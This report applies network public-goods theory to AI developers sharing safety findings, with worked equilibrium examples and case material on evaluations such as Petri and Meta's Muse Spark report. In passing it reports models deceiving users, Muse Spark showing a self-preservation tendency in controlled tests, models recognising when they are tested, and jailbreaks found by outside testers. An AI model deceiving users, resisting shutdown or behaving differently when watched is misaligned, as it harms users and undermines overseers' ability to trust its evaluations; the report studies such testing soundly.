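# Free-riding and safety effort among AI developers that can see one another's findings

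## What kind of good is a safety finding that competitors can use?

Free-riding on AI safety work means doing less of it because other people's work already supplies the benefit. This report considers free-riding among developers, the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A safety finding is knowledge that lowers the chance that an AI system does harm, such as a test that detects when a model deceives its user, a training method that makes deception rarer, or a report of something that went wrong. A developer's safety effort is the money, staff and computing power it uses to produce findings. Developers publish some of their findings, and their competitors can then use them.

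Economists have a well-developed theory of what people do when they can use each other's work. Much of the theory about networks, where each person sees only some of the others' results, came from thinking about farmers, firms and communities. Whether the theory also applies to AI developers depends on what kind of good a safety finding is.

### One test, from its maker to its rivals

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a useful example. Petri is a free toolkit from the company that makes the Claude models. One AI model, the auditor, plays out invented situations with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving the user. Anthropic's researchers had to rewrite the auditor's instructions many times because early versions asked leading questions or gave up after a single refusal. Their first broad trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Five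 models took turns as auditor and as judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The work clearly cost money, though Anthropic didn't say how much.

Some of the results were about competitors' products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 all deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. A rival that read the page learned something about its own model that it had not paid to find out, and it could download the instrument as well. Anthropic gives one indication of what the instrument is worth. A test of how far models rely on their written-out reasoning had taken its researchers more than an afternoon to build by hand, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. (The comparison flatters the tool a little, since the researchers had already solved the problem once.)

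Competitors use one another's safety tests. Anthropic has released the materials for a test called Agentic Misalignment so that other developers can run it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, includes that test among many others. Muse Spark scored 47.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.0 (lower is better). Meta concluded that Muse Spark has some tendency towards self-preservation in controlled settings. Meta still had to pay to run the test and interpret the result, but it didn't have to pay to design the test because Anthropic had already done so.

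### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is not diminished by use, and its supplier cannot easily keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four possible combinations of these properties with examples from international affairs. An oil reserve is a private good because use depletes it and its owner can keep others out. Ocean fish are also depleted by use, but nobody can keep others from catching them, so they are a common good. A satellite network is a club good because its operator can exclude people, although one more user takes nothing away from the others. A stable climate has both properties of a public good.

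A published safety test is a public good, like the climate. Before publication, it is more like a club good with one member. This makes the AI case awkward, because the developer who makes a safety finding usually decides whether it becomes public, at least for a while, whereas nobody makes that decision about the climate.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. *Position* (2025), a proposal that developers release small versions of their models, applies his argument to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that its results also benefit others. Both features make underinvestment in safety research more likely.

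A small example gives a sense of how far safety effort can fall short. Suppose four developers can see and use everything the others find. Write *E* for their total safety effort. Each developer gains 2√*E* from this total and loses 1 for every unit of effort it makes itself. The square root makes returns diminish, so the first unit of total effort is worth 2 to each developer, but it takes three more units to add another 2.

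A developer deciding for itself compares its own benefit from one more unit with its own cost. The extra benefit is the slope of 2√*E*, which is 1/√*E*, and the extra cost is 1, so the two are equal at *E* = 1. A developer gains by doing more if the total is below 1, and any contributor gains by cutting back if it is above 1. The four together therefore supply one unit, and joint welfare (everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs) is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7.

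This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to laboratories choosing how fast to develop. In equilibrium, no laboratory does better by changing its pace while the others keep to theirs. The players may still dislike the outcome. If the four chose *E* together, they would count all four benefits and maximise 8√*E* − *E*. The condition becomes 4/√*E* = 1, which gives *E* = 16 and joint welfare of 32 − 16 = 16.

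| Arrangement | Total effort | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use another's findings | 4 | 4 |
| All can use everything, and each decides alone | 1 | 7 |
| All can use everything, and they decide together | 16 | 16 |

The top row shows four laboratories that cannot use one another's findings. Each makes its stand-alone effort, *e*\*, the amount it would choose if it could use nobody else's findings, which here is 1. Sharing findings cuts total effort from 4 to 1 and still leaves the developers better off, because they stop doing the same work four times. But none of the effort saved goes into more safety, since each developer benefits from one unit of effort both before and after. A fall in total effort is therefore poor evidence of harm by itself. The four developers' loss from free-riding is the difference between 7 and 16.

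An informal agreement would not close that gap either. Suppose the four developers agree on 16 units and do 4 each, so that each nets 8 − 4 = 4. A developer that quietly does nothing still benefits from the other 12 units and nets 2√12, or about 6.9.

The example leaves out everyone who is not a developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. If the public gained as much from safety effort as the four developers do together, the best total would be 64 rather than 16. Harm to third parties is a separate problem from free-riding, because it would weaken even a lone developer's reason to invest in safety. The example also makes assumptions that are open to doubt: that the developers are identical, that their efforts simply add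 up, that using a finding costs nothing, and that nobody loses customers by helping a rival.

### Two reasons for doing too little

The idea that AI developers might collectively do too little came into the literature by another route, through concern about competition to be first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing from OpenAI, described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it is better off not cooperating. Testing a system takes time and money, and a developer that stops to test may lose the advantage of being first. When one developer cuts corners to get ahead, the others have a reason to do the same. They noted that latecomers often do better than pioneers, partly by free-riding on the pioneer's research, and they confined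 their argument to cases in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Four laboratories that kept all their findings secret could still race each other into doing no testing at all. The four developers in the example are not racing, yet they stop at one unit when sixteen would serve them best. Blomquist and colleagues describe this second mechanism, arguing that a developer may underinvest because it can enjoy others' safety work without bearing the cost. Their report reviews several earlier statements, from international dialogues and the United Nations, that had begun to treat AI safety or knowledge about it as a public good.

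The difference matters for what follows when one developer sees another do more. Efforts are strategic substitutes if more by others makes a developer do less, and strategic complements if it makes the developer do more. In the four-developer example they are substitutes, one for one: if the others already supply a full unit, the best reply is zero. Askell and colleagues mostly have complements in mind. They list five things that favour cooperation, and the first is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate too. (The other four concern payoffs: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a large loss when nobody cooperates.)

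Trust does not always increase effort, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose two developers with the benefits and costs from the example each choose between one unit of effort and none. If both do the work, each nets 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83. If only one does, it nets 1 and the other nets 2. If neither does, both get nothing. A developer that expects the other to do nothing should therefore do the work, but one that is more than about 85 percent sure the other will do it should make no effort. In this case, more trust leads to less effort. Askell and colleagues set aside such games, which are called anti-coordination games, but they may be the central case for findings that anyone can use.

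### What a rival can see, and of whom

"Transparency" between developers can mean at least three things: a developer might see a rival's findings, how much effort the rival puts into safety, or how capable the rival's models are. Only the findings supply the public good. If OpenAI learned what share of its computing power Google devotes to safety, that would change OpenAI's beliefs about Google, and through them perhaps OpenAI's own choices, but it would not in itself make OpenAI's models safer. Gan makes this point about proposals to monitor computing power, which would have different effects from publication because monitoring makes no finding public. Askell and colleagues value openness about what a company is doing because it lets trust build. Learning about a rival's capability also changes a developer's beliefs, by showing it how far ahead or behind it is and so how much it stands to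 lose by going slowly.

Published documents tend to mix all this together. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports that the model dropped a correct answer in favour of a user's confidently wrong one 0.04 percent of the time, on a test that xAI built for internal use. Readers learn that xAI checks for this and that the model did well, but they do not get the test. For the honesty figure in the same document, xAI derived the data from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a public test of whether models lie under pressure, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, and it describes the change, which is itself a small finding that others can use.

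So xAI can use work that others publish while keeping some of its own tests out of their reach. An observation network is a map of which developers can see and use which others' safety findings. In the four-developer example, every link is present. Real networks have gaps, and some links run only one way. Others run both ways. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's work had taught it about limitations in its own.

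A second network, the competition network, shows which developers take customers, staff or prestige from which others. Anthropic and OpenAI are linked in both networks, but the two networks can differ. For example, a developer could learn a lot from a laboratory that sells nothing, and lose customers to another whose safety work it never sees. How much safety effort a developer makes can depend on its place in both networks.

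### Safety work that fits the definition badly

Much safety work is only partly a public good among developers, or not one at all. Some of it applies to only one product. Before launching Muse Spark, Meta had outside testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. They found a handful, and Meta patched most of them in its Meta AI assistant. Those patches don't protect people who use Gemini, although a description of the attacks might help Google protect them.

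Competitors could use other safety work, but it stays inside the company that did it. Askell and colleagues observed that research results, data and code are often hard to separate from a company's product plans. Blomquist and colleagues expect such barriers to be temporary because AI researchers have historically published openly and knowledge eventually leaks out. But publishing habits can change, and in a fast-moving field a year's delay may take up most of a finding's useful life.

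Some safety work also makes a model more capable. Blomquist and colleagues count monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as reasonably separate from capability. They count improvements in reliability and much research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as entangled with it. A developer that publishes an entangled method helps its rivals make their products more capable as well as safer, which changes its reasons for publishing.

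Anthropic has pointed out that evaluations take a long time to develop and can become obsolete when they end up in the training data of later models. Meta's results are consistent with this. Muse Spark often stated that it was being tested when given public benchmarks, but almost never did so on Meta's internal tests for dangerous capabilities. When Meta checked whether this affected the model's behaviour, it found an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external tests with public materials. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the public and internal tests also cover different subjects, and Meta offers publicity only as a possible factor.

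If it is right, though, a published test differs from the climate. One developer's use takes nothing from another's, but publication gradually makes the test less useful to both. Someone has to keep repairing it, and the repairs are also a public good. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the old ones more realistic. The more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible moves by the auditor together reduced Claude models' rate of recognising the tests by a median of 47 percent. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation.

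## How much safety work does a developer do when it can use others' findings?

When all four developers in the example can use all of one another's findings, they supply one unit of safety effort in total. The amount is harder to work out when each developer can use the findings of only some of the others. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) solves this problem for people who share a good with their neighbours, and much of the later literature starts from its model.

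They were not writing about AI. Their main example was innovation, because other people can use part of what an innovator learns, as Kundu and Pandey (2021) note in *Multiple Public Goods in Networks*. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) give further examples in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, such as heating a flat, which also warms the flats next door, and company research that spills over to competitors. Safety research looks a lot like that last example, but the results are general, and applying them to AI developers needs its own defence.

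### What one developer does

Each player *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which can't be negative. Its neighbours are the players it has a link to, and *Xᵢ* stands for their total effort. The player's payoff is

*b*(*xᵢ* + *Xᵢ*) − *c* × *xᵢ*

The function *b* gives a player's benefit from all the effort it can use, both its own and its neighbours'. It is increasing and concave, so more effort always helps, but each further unit helps less than the one before. Every unit of effort has the same cost, *c*, for every player. If the players are AI developers, *b* is what a developer gains from safer systems, and its neighbours are the developers whose findings it can use. Findings travel only one link, so if A can use B's findings and B can use C's, A gets nothing from C unless A and C are also linked.

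Take a developer with no neighbours. It gains by adding effort as long as the next bit brings in more than it costs, that is, as long as the slope *b*′(*x*) is greater than *c*. The slope falls as effort grows, so there is one point at which the developer should stop. That point is the stand-alone effort *e*\*, and it satisfies

*b*′(*e*\*) = *c*

Such a point exists only if the first bit of effort is worth more than it costs and further effort eventually is not. In the running example, *b* is 2√*x*, with slope 1/√*x*, and *c* is 1, so *e*\* is 1. If a unit of effort cost 2 instead, the condition would be 1/√*x* = 2, and the stand-alone effort would fall to 1/4.

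A developer with neighbours benefits from their safety effort as well as its own, but bears the burden only of its own. It therefore wants the total to reach *e*\* and has no reason to raise it further. Its best response is to do *e*\* − *Xᵢ*, where *Xᵢ* is its neighbours' total effort, or nothing if that number is negative. With *e*\* = 1, a developer whose neighbours do 0.3 will do 0.7, and one whose neighbours do 1.4 will do nothing. Each unit of effort by a neighbour reduces the developer's own effort by one unit, until the developer is doing nothing. For a given total, it makes no difference how many neighbours there are or which of them does the work.

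A developer has no reason to randomise its safety effort. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, point out that when benefits are concave, a player always does better by choosing the average of several effort levels than by picking one of them at random.

Kundu and Pandey prove that the best-response rule has two consequences for every Nash equilibrium. Every player has access to at least *e*\*, because a player with less would gain by adding effort. Any player that does some work itself has access to exactly *e*\*, because with more it would gain by cutting back.

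I find it easiest to read these as good news and bad news.

Free-riding never leaves a developer with fewer safety findings than it would have had on its own. A developer with access to more than that does no safety work itself. If it has *d* neighbours, it can use at most *d* times *e*\*, because no neighbour does more than *e*\*.

### Which developers do the work

Bramoullé and Kranton sort equilibria by who contributes. In a specialised equilibrium, some players make as much effort as they would alone, and the rest make none. In a distributed equilibrium, every player makes some effort. They call any other equilibrium hybrid.

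When four developers can all use one another's findings, an equilibrium is distributed if each does a quarter of a unit of safety work and specialised if one does the whole unit. A hybrid equilibrium is possible when the four are in a line, A–B–C–D, and each can use only the findings of the developers next to it. In this example, A and B do half a unit each, C does nothing and D does a full unit. A and B each have a full unit once they use the other's half. C has no reason to work because it can use half a unit from B and a whole one from D. D gets nothing from C, so it has to do the full unit itself.

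*Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) shows that there is no distributed equilibrium, so somebody must free-ride, in any observation network where a developer F has only one neighbour, G, and G has other neighbours. If F and G both work, their efforts add up to *e*\*, the total G wants. G would cut back if any of its other neighbours also worked, so in equilibrium those neighbours do nothing.

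In a specialised equilibrium, every developer does either *e*\* (the workers) or nothing (the free-riders), and none wants to change. No two workers can be linked, because each could then use at least twice *e*\* and would gain by cutting back. Every free-rider must be linked to at least one worker, because otherwise it would have nothing to use and would gain by starting work. Specialised equilibria are therefore exactly the cases in which the workers form what mathematicians call a maximal independent set, meaning that no two members are linked and any developer added to the set would be linked to a member.

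Conversely, any maximal independent set gives a specialised equilibrium in which its members do *e*\* each and everyone else does nothing. A member's neighbours all lie outside the set and do no work, so the member's best response is *e*\*. A player outside the set has at least one neighbour inside it, so its best response is zero. The specialised equilibria therefore correspond exactly to the maximal independent sets.

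As *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) explains, the largest of these sets gives the specialised equilibrium with the most contributors, but much smaller sets can also be maximal.

Every network contains a maximal independent set, and Zenou's lecture slides, *Games on Networks*, give a simple procedure for finding one. The procedure picks any developer, puts it to work and excuses all its neighbours. It then repeats this with any developer that is neither working nor excused, until none is left. No two workers are linked, because each worker's neighbours are excused, and every excused developer is linked to a worker. So every network with two-way links has an equilibrium in which some players do all the work and the rest free-ride, which is the central result of the 2007 article.

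The procedure can give different answers depending on where it starts. In the line of four, starting with A and then choosing C makes A and C the workers, while starting with B makes B and D the workers. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015), a survey of the field, notes that every connected network has several equilibria, and that their number can grow exponentially with the number of players. This seriously limits what the theory can forecast, because it narrows down the pattern of work without identifying which developers will do it.

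The existence result also depends on the links running both ways. Suppose A can use B's findings, B can use C's and C can use A's, but none can use findings in the other direction. If A does a full unit, C does nothing, so B does a full unit, and then A should do nothing. No specialised equilibrium therefore exists. In the only equilibrium, each of the three does half a unit. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) extends the model to one-way links, which also exist among AI developers.

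### Four developers in three networks

The running example makes it possible to compare networks. As before, joint welfare is 4 with no links and 7 with every link present.

When every developer is linked to every other, any split of the single unit of safety work is an equilibrium and gives the same joint welfare. The developers will still care about the split, because one that does the whole unit nets 1 while the others net 2 each, and an equal split gives everyone 1.75.

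A star has one developer, the hub, with links to three outer developers that have no links among themselves. One could imagine three laboratories that each exchange findings with the same large company but never with one another. Let *h* be the hub's effort. Each outer developer can use only the hub's findings and so does 1 − *h*. That gives the hub 3(1 − *h*) from its neighbours. If the hub does any work, its own effort and theirs must add up to 1:

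*h* + 3(1 − *h*) = 1

The only solution is *h* = 1, so the hub works alone. If the hub does no work, each outer developer does a full unit, and the hub has no reason to do any because it can use all three units. These are the only two equilibria, so the even splits that were possible with every link present are no longer equilibria.

When only the hub works, it nets 1 and each outer developer nets 2, for a total of 7. When only the outer developers work, each of them nets 1 and the hub gets 2√3, or about 3.46, for a total of about 6.46.

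| Observation network | Who works | Total effort | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Each developer does 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Every link | Any split of 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Star | The hub does 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Star | Each outer developer does 1 | 3 | 6.46 |

In the star, then, the developers are slightly worse off in the equilibrium with three times as much safety effort. This doesn't depend on the square root. That equilibrium takes two extra units of effort, and only the hub ends up with more findings to use. Since the hub already had *e*\* in the other equilibrium, the extra findings are worth less to it than the effort needed to produce them.

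But joint welfare here still leaves out the public, including the victims of AI-made intimate imagery, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the public gains as much from safety findings as the developers do, the benefits double while the costs stay the same. Welfare is then 2 × 8 − 1 = 15 when the hub works and about 2 × 9.46 − 3 = 15.9 when the outer developers do, which reverses the ranking. A policymaker who took the first ranking as advice to concentrate safety work in one company would be ignoring the benefits to the public, whom the work is supposed to protect.

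Both equilibria in the star also fall far short of what the developers could achieve together. Under Naghizadeh and Liu's general condition for a joint optimum, a player should add effort until the combined extra benefit to itself and everyone who can use its findings equals the extra cost. All four developers can use the hub's findings, so the condition for the hub is 4/√*h* = 1, and it should do 16 units. The outer developers should do nothing, because another unit from one of them would be worth only about a quarter to itself and a quarter to the hub. Joint welfare would then be 16, the same as the best outcome with all six links present, so the shortfall isn't due to the star having only three. The hub has no reason to do 16 units because it would bear the whole cost and get only a quarter of the benefit.

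### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

These results depend on the assumptions that a neighbour's effort is a perfect substitute for one's own, that costs are linear, that everyone chooses once and at the same time, that the network is fixed and known, and that the players are not rivals.

A published test or toolkit is roughly a perfect substitute for one a developer would build itself, although each developer still has to run the test on its own model, as Meta did with Anthropic's test. A patch for one developer's product barely substitutes for another developer's own work. Economists handle the cases in between by multiplying neighbours' effort by a spillover rate, δ. At δ = 0.5, a unit of effort by a neighbour displaces half a unit of a developer's own.

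Safety effort is also not one thing. A developer might do a lot of work on tests for deception and none on defences against jailbreaks. Kundu and Pandey extend the model to several public goods, each with its own cost, and find that the earlier result holds for each good separately: in a specialised equilibrium, the contributors to each good form a maximal independent set. If four developers can all use everything and there are four kinds of safety finding, each developer could do all the work on one kind and free-ride on the other three. So the fact that every large developer does some safety research is not evidence against free-riding. One would have to look at each kind of work separately. (The extension assumes that having more of one good doesn't change the value of another, which is doubtful here, since a better test makes it easier to tell whether a training method works.)

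The assumption of linear cost is harder to defend, and it can be wrong in two opposite ways. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (Cheng, Deng and Ma, 2025) argues that the cost of contributing to a digital public good often rises with each contribution. The basic facts in a Wikipedia article are easy to add, but checking and deepening it takes specialist knowledge. Safety research may well be similar, with the easy failures found first. If effort *x* costs *x*²/2 instead of *x*, a developer on its own still does one unit. When all four can use one another's findings, each does about 0.63, and the total is about 2.5 rather than 1. No developer free-rides completely, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

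*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes upfront costs to safety research, and these have the opposite effect. A developer that wants to do any interpretability work, for example, needs a team and software. Suppose cost is linear again, but doing any work at all carries a fixed charge of 0.1. In an equal split among four, a developer that stops saves its quarter-unit of effort plus the charge and loses only about 0.27 in benefits, so it should stop. Working through the other splits in the same way shows that a charge of just a tenth of the stand-alone budget leaves only equilibria in which one developer does everything. Real safety research probably has both a high cost of entry and rising costs later on, and which of them dominates is an empirical question.

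Developers revise their plans all the time, so the assumption that they choose once and simultaneously is false, but this may matter less than it seems to. Misiak and Dziubiński study players who revise one at a time, in random order, each making its best response to what the others are currently doing. This process can reach an equilibrium, and the order of moves helps determine which one. Suppose four developers each do a full unit of safety work and can all see one another's findings. The first to revise finds three units available from the others and stops working. The second finds two and also stops, as does the third, which finds one. The fourth, the slowest to react, finds none and continues, so it ends up doing all the work.

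In the star, with the same starting point, the hub keeps working only if all three outer developers revise before it does. If the order is random, this happens one time in four; otherwise, the outer developers end up doing the work.

A bigger worry is speed, since Misiak and Dziubiński find that adjustment can be slow in some networks. Part of the network settles, then late in the process a player that had been inactive starts working and sets off a new round of changes. A developer that sets research budgets once or twice a year might not get through many rounds before the technology changes. Developers can also base their choices on what others did earlier, which the best-response rule leaves out. For this sort of reason, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that choose their development speed at every date.

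A developer's best response depends only on the total effort of its neighbours, so it can ignore the rest of the network. But it must know that total, and in practice it sees published findings rather than effort.

The assumption that the network is fixed fits much worse, because a developer can cut a link by not publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, calls this safety hoarding and suggests several motives. A laboratory might want an advantage over its rivals if the law becomes stricter, or a reputation as the only safe developer. It might also want to hide a safety method that would be expensive to adopt, or to avoid research that brings bad publicity. These are conjectures about decision-makers' motives and don't show what they have done.

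Developers in the model have another motive for secrecy, which doesn't depend on taking customers from rivals. Suppose that all four developers can use everything and that one of them has been doing the whole unit, netting 1. If it stops publishing but can still read what the others publish, those three have to supply a unit among themselves. It can then stop working, use their unit and net 2. If all four do the same, though, they are back to having no links, and each nets 1. Kundu and Pandey mention that people may refuse to share with those who give nothing back, which could check this behaviour. Private channels would make such refusals easier, since a developer can exclude a particular rival from a private exchange but not from a public web page. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide such channels, and that company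 lawyers might approve sharing there that they would block in public.

Of the model's assumptions, the absence of rivalry fits AI developers worst. In the model, a developer that does all the work loses nothing when others use its findings. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) observes that the leading laboratories, whatever they say about benefiting humanity, are private companies with a reason to beat their competitors and gain market share. Such a developer may hold back work that would help a rival. It may also do more work because a rival has done more. Naghizadeh and Liu note that a firm sometimes has to experiment more when its neighbours do, to remain competitive. In that case efforts are complements, and the best-response rule wrongly predicts that a developer will do less when others do more.

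## Do a few developers end up doing most of the work?

The basic model usually has several equilibria, some with one developer doing all the work and some with the work shared. To narrow them down, Bramoullé and Kranton asked which are stable, meaning that play returns to them after a small disturbance. Developers misjudge budgets, lose staff and cancel projects, so an arrangement that can't recover from a small disturbance probably won't last.

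### Which arrangements survive a slip

Suppose a free-rider relies on a single contributor, which does the full stand-alone effort of 1. If the contributor's effort slips to 0.99, the free-rider does the missing 0.01 itself. The contributor can use that 0.01 too, so it has no reason to go back to 1, and the two developers don't return to the original equilibrium.

A free-rider linked to two contributors has two units of effort available. If one contributor cuts its effort to 0.99, the free-rider still has 1.99 units and does nothing. Since nobody makes up the difference, the contributor returns to a full unit. Bramoullé and Kranton proved that an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is specialised and every free-rider has links to at least two contributors.

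A star in which only the hub works fails this test. If the hub slips from 1 unit of effort to 0.99, each of the three outer developers makes up the missing 0.01, because none of them can see that the others are doing the same. The hub can now use 0.03 from its neighbours, so it cuts its own effort to 0.97. Each outer developer then does 0.03, the hub cuts to 0.91, and the gap keeps tripling until the hub does nothing and the outer developers do a full unit each. This arrangement is stable because the hub has three contributors, and a small slip by one of them still leaves it with more than it needs.

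Stability therefore spreads the work among developers in a star network, but in other networks it can favor concentration. For example, two large laboratories might be unable to use each other's findings, while ten small developers exchange findings with both laboratories but not among themselves. If each laboratory does one unit of work and the small developers do none, the arrangement withstands small deviations in effort, because each small developer has access to the findings of two laboratories and needs only one.

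The theorem implies, however, that no equilibrium passes the test when all four developers can use everything. This is because a slip by one developer leads to a slightly different split of the same unit, and that split is also an equilibrium. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, avoid this problem by testing whole sets of equilibria. A set is stable if play that starts near it returns to it, even if it ends at a different equilibrium in the set. For two linked developers, all the ways of splitting the unit form one stable set.

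Their condition is easy to check. For each contributor in a specialised equilibrium, the free-riders who have no other contributor to rely on must all be linked to one another. A connected set of equilibria is stable if it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and every specialised equilibrium in it passes this check. The links matter because they let the free-riders see one another's adjustments, so that together they make up 0.01 rather than 0.03. The lone hub in a star still fails, but a lone contributor passes when everyone is linked to everyone else.

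Bervoets and Faure also prove that every network has at least one stable set, and that the specialised equilibrium with the most contributors always belongs to one. They counted the stable sets in all 11.7 million connected networks of ten players, and 68 percent had only one. This makes forecasting easier than the number of equilibria suggests. It helps least in the case closest to open publication, where every developer can use all the others' findings. In that case, one developer doing all the work and everyone doing an equal share belong to the same stable set, so stability gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

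### The law of the few

So far the network has been fixed. In practice a developer also chooses whose work to follow, and following it takes staff time. In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) let players choose both their effort and their links. They had people and consumer information in mind rather than AI. Earlier surveys had found that 20 to 25 percent of people supplied much of the information that everyone else used about products and politics, although they seemed much like the rest. Galeotti and Goyal asked whether identical people could end up in such different roles if each simply did what was best for themselves.

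Their payoffs are the same as in the basic model, except that each link costs *k* to the player who forms it. Both players can then use each other's findings. If *k* is more than the cost of the stand-alone effort, nobody forms links and everyone works alone. The following argument for concentration applies when *k* is less.

Following another developer that does *x* units saves the follower up to *x* units of its own effort, worth *c* × *x*, so following is worthwhile only if *x* is greater than *k*/*c*. If one working developer finds a contributor worth following, all the others do too, because they face the same costs. So the contributors all follow one another, and by the best-response rule their efforts add up to exactly *e*\*. Everyone else follows all the contributors and does nothing.

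This puts a ceiling on the number of contributors. Suppose *e*\* and *c* are both 1, and a link costs 0.3. Each contributor must do more than 0.3 to be worth following, and together they do 1, so three at most can supply the free-riders. That is true whether there are ten developers or a thousand. As the group grows, the share of its members who contribute shrinks towards zero. When a link costs more than half the stand-alone effort, there is room for only one contributor. (These results are for strict equilibria, in which every player would actually lose by changing its choice. Other equilibria exist, but they depend on players being exactly indifferent between linking and working.)

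Galeotti and Goyal show that if one player's costs are slightly lower than everyone else's, that player becomes the only hub, because it wants a slightly higher total than the others do. In the running example, a developer with costs 5 percent below the rest wants a total of about 1.11, while the others are satisfied with 1. The others will never supply as much as it wants, so it always has a reason to work, and once it works, they have little reason to. In one equilibrium it does everything. In the only other strict equilibrium, it does about 0.95 and the others about 0.05 each when there are four developers. Benefiting slightly more from the findings has the same effect as having slightly lower costs.

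I would be cautious about applying the ceiling to AI, because there are not thousands of leading developers, and reading and adapting a rival's published work probably takes much less effort than producing it. If a link took 5 percent of the effort a developer would make alone, the ceiling would be 19 contributors, which would not constrain a group of five. The part of the theory about cost advantage still applies to a small group.

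The result also depends on who has to agree to a link. One-sided links describe published findings fairly well, since anyone can read a public web page, but private exchange requires both sides to take part. When Galeotti and Goyal require mutual consent and split the cost of a link equally, every player must contribute at least *k*/2*c*, because nobody will share the cost of a link with someone who offers too little in return. Everyone can then contribute the same amount in equilibrium. If players can also pay one another for access, hubs become possible again, because a free-rider can compensate a contributor, but the equal arrangements remain possible too.

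In a second version of the model, players also pass on what they have learned from others, so findings can travel further than one link. Some hubs then become what Galeotti and Goyal call connectors, which do no work of their own but link those who do with everyone else. A well-connected organisation could therefore be central to AI safety research while producing little of it. In that case, a map of who follows whom would mislead readers about who does the work.

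### When a rival's finding is worth less than one's own

Both arguments so far assume that a rival's finding is worth as much as one's own. The case against concentration starts by dropping this assumption. In *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) solve the model for any spillover rate δ between 0 and 1. A developer that would do 1 unit of effort alone reduces it by δ times its neighbours' total effort, down to a minimum of zero.

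Suppose four developers can all use one another's findings, δ = 0.5, and each does *x* units of work. Each then gets 0.5 × 3*x* = 1.5*x* from the others and does the remaining 1 − 1.5*x* itself. Solving *x* = 1 − 1.5*x* gives *x* = 0.4, so total effort is 1.6. This is the only equilibrium. If one developer did one unit and the others did nothing, each of the others would get only half a unit from it, so they would start working, and the first developer would then cut back.

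Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on how strongly the network amplifies a disturbance, which is measured by the network's lowest eigenvalue. A disturbance can be described by giving each developer a number that shows how far its effort is above or below its equilibrium level. Replacing each developer's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers usually changes the pattern, but for certain patterns it multiplies every number by the same factor. These factors are the network's eigenvalues. The lowest is negative in any network with links, and in its pattern some developers' efforts are above their equilibrium levels while others' are below.

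In the star, the pattern is √3 for the hub and −1 for each outer developer. The hub's neighbours sum to −3, and each outer developer's only neighbour is the hub, so its sum is √3. Each sum is −√3 times the developer's original number, so the lowest eigenvalue is −√3, or about −1.73. When every link is present, the pattern 1, −1, 0, 0 becomes −1, 1, 0, 0, so the lowest eigenvalue is only −1.

When a developer's neighbours change their effort, the developer changes its own in the opposite direction, by δ times the sum of their changes. Each round of responses therefore multiplies a disturbance with the critical pattern by δ times the size of the lowest eigenvalue. If this product is below 1, the disturbance fades, and Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium and that it is stable. If the product is above 1, there may be several equilibria, and in every stable one at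 least one developer makes no effort.

When developers can all use one another's findings, the size of the eigenvalue is 1, so its product with δ is below 1 whenever δ is below 1. Even at δ = 0.9, the only equilibrium has each of the four identical developers making a safety effort of about 0.27. The lopsided splits possible at δ = 1 disappear as soon as rivals' findings lose a little of their value.

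In the star, the product at δ = 0.5 is about 0.87, so again there is only one equilibrium, but the hub does nothing and each outer developer does a full unit. The hub gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from its neighbours, more than it needs, while the outer developers get nothing from the hub. This is the only equilibrium whenever 1/3 ≤ δ < 1. Below 1/3 all four work, though the hub does less than the others. At δ = 0.2, it does about 0.45 and they do about 0.91 each. A developer that exchanges findings with all the others is therefore the least likely to do the work, unless it has some other reason to do more.

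| Observation network | δ | Effort of each developer | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link | 0.5 | 0.4 each | 1.6 |
| Every link | 0.9 | 0.27 each | 1.08 |
| Star | 0.2 | Hub 0.45, others 0.91 | 3.18 |
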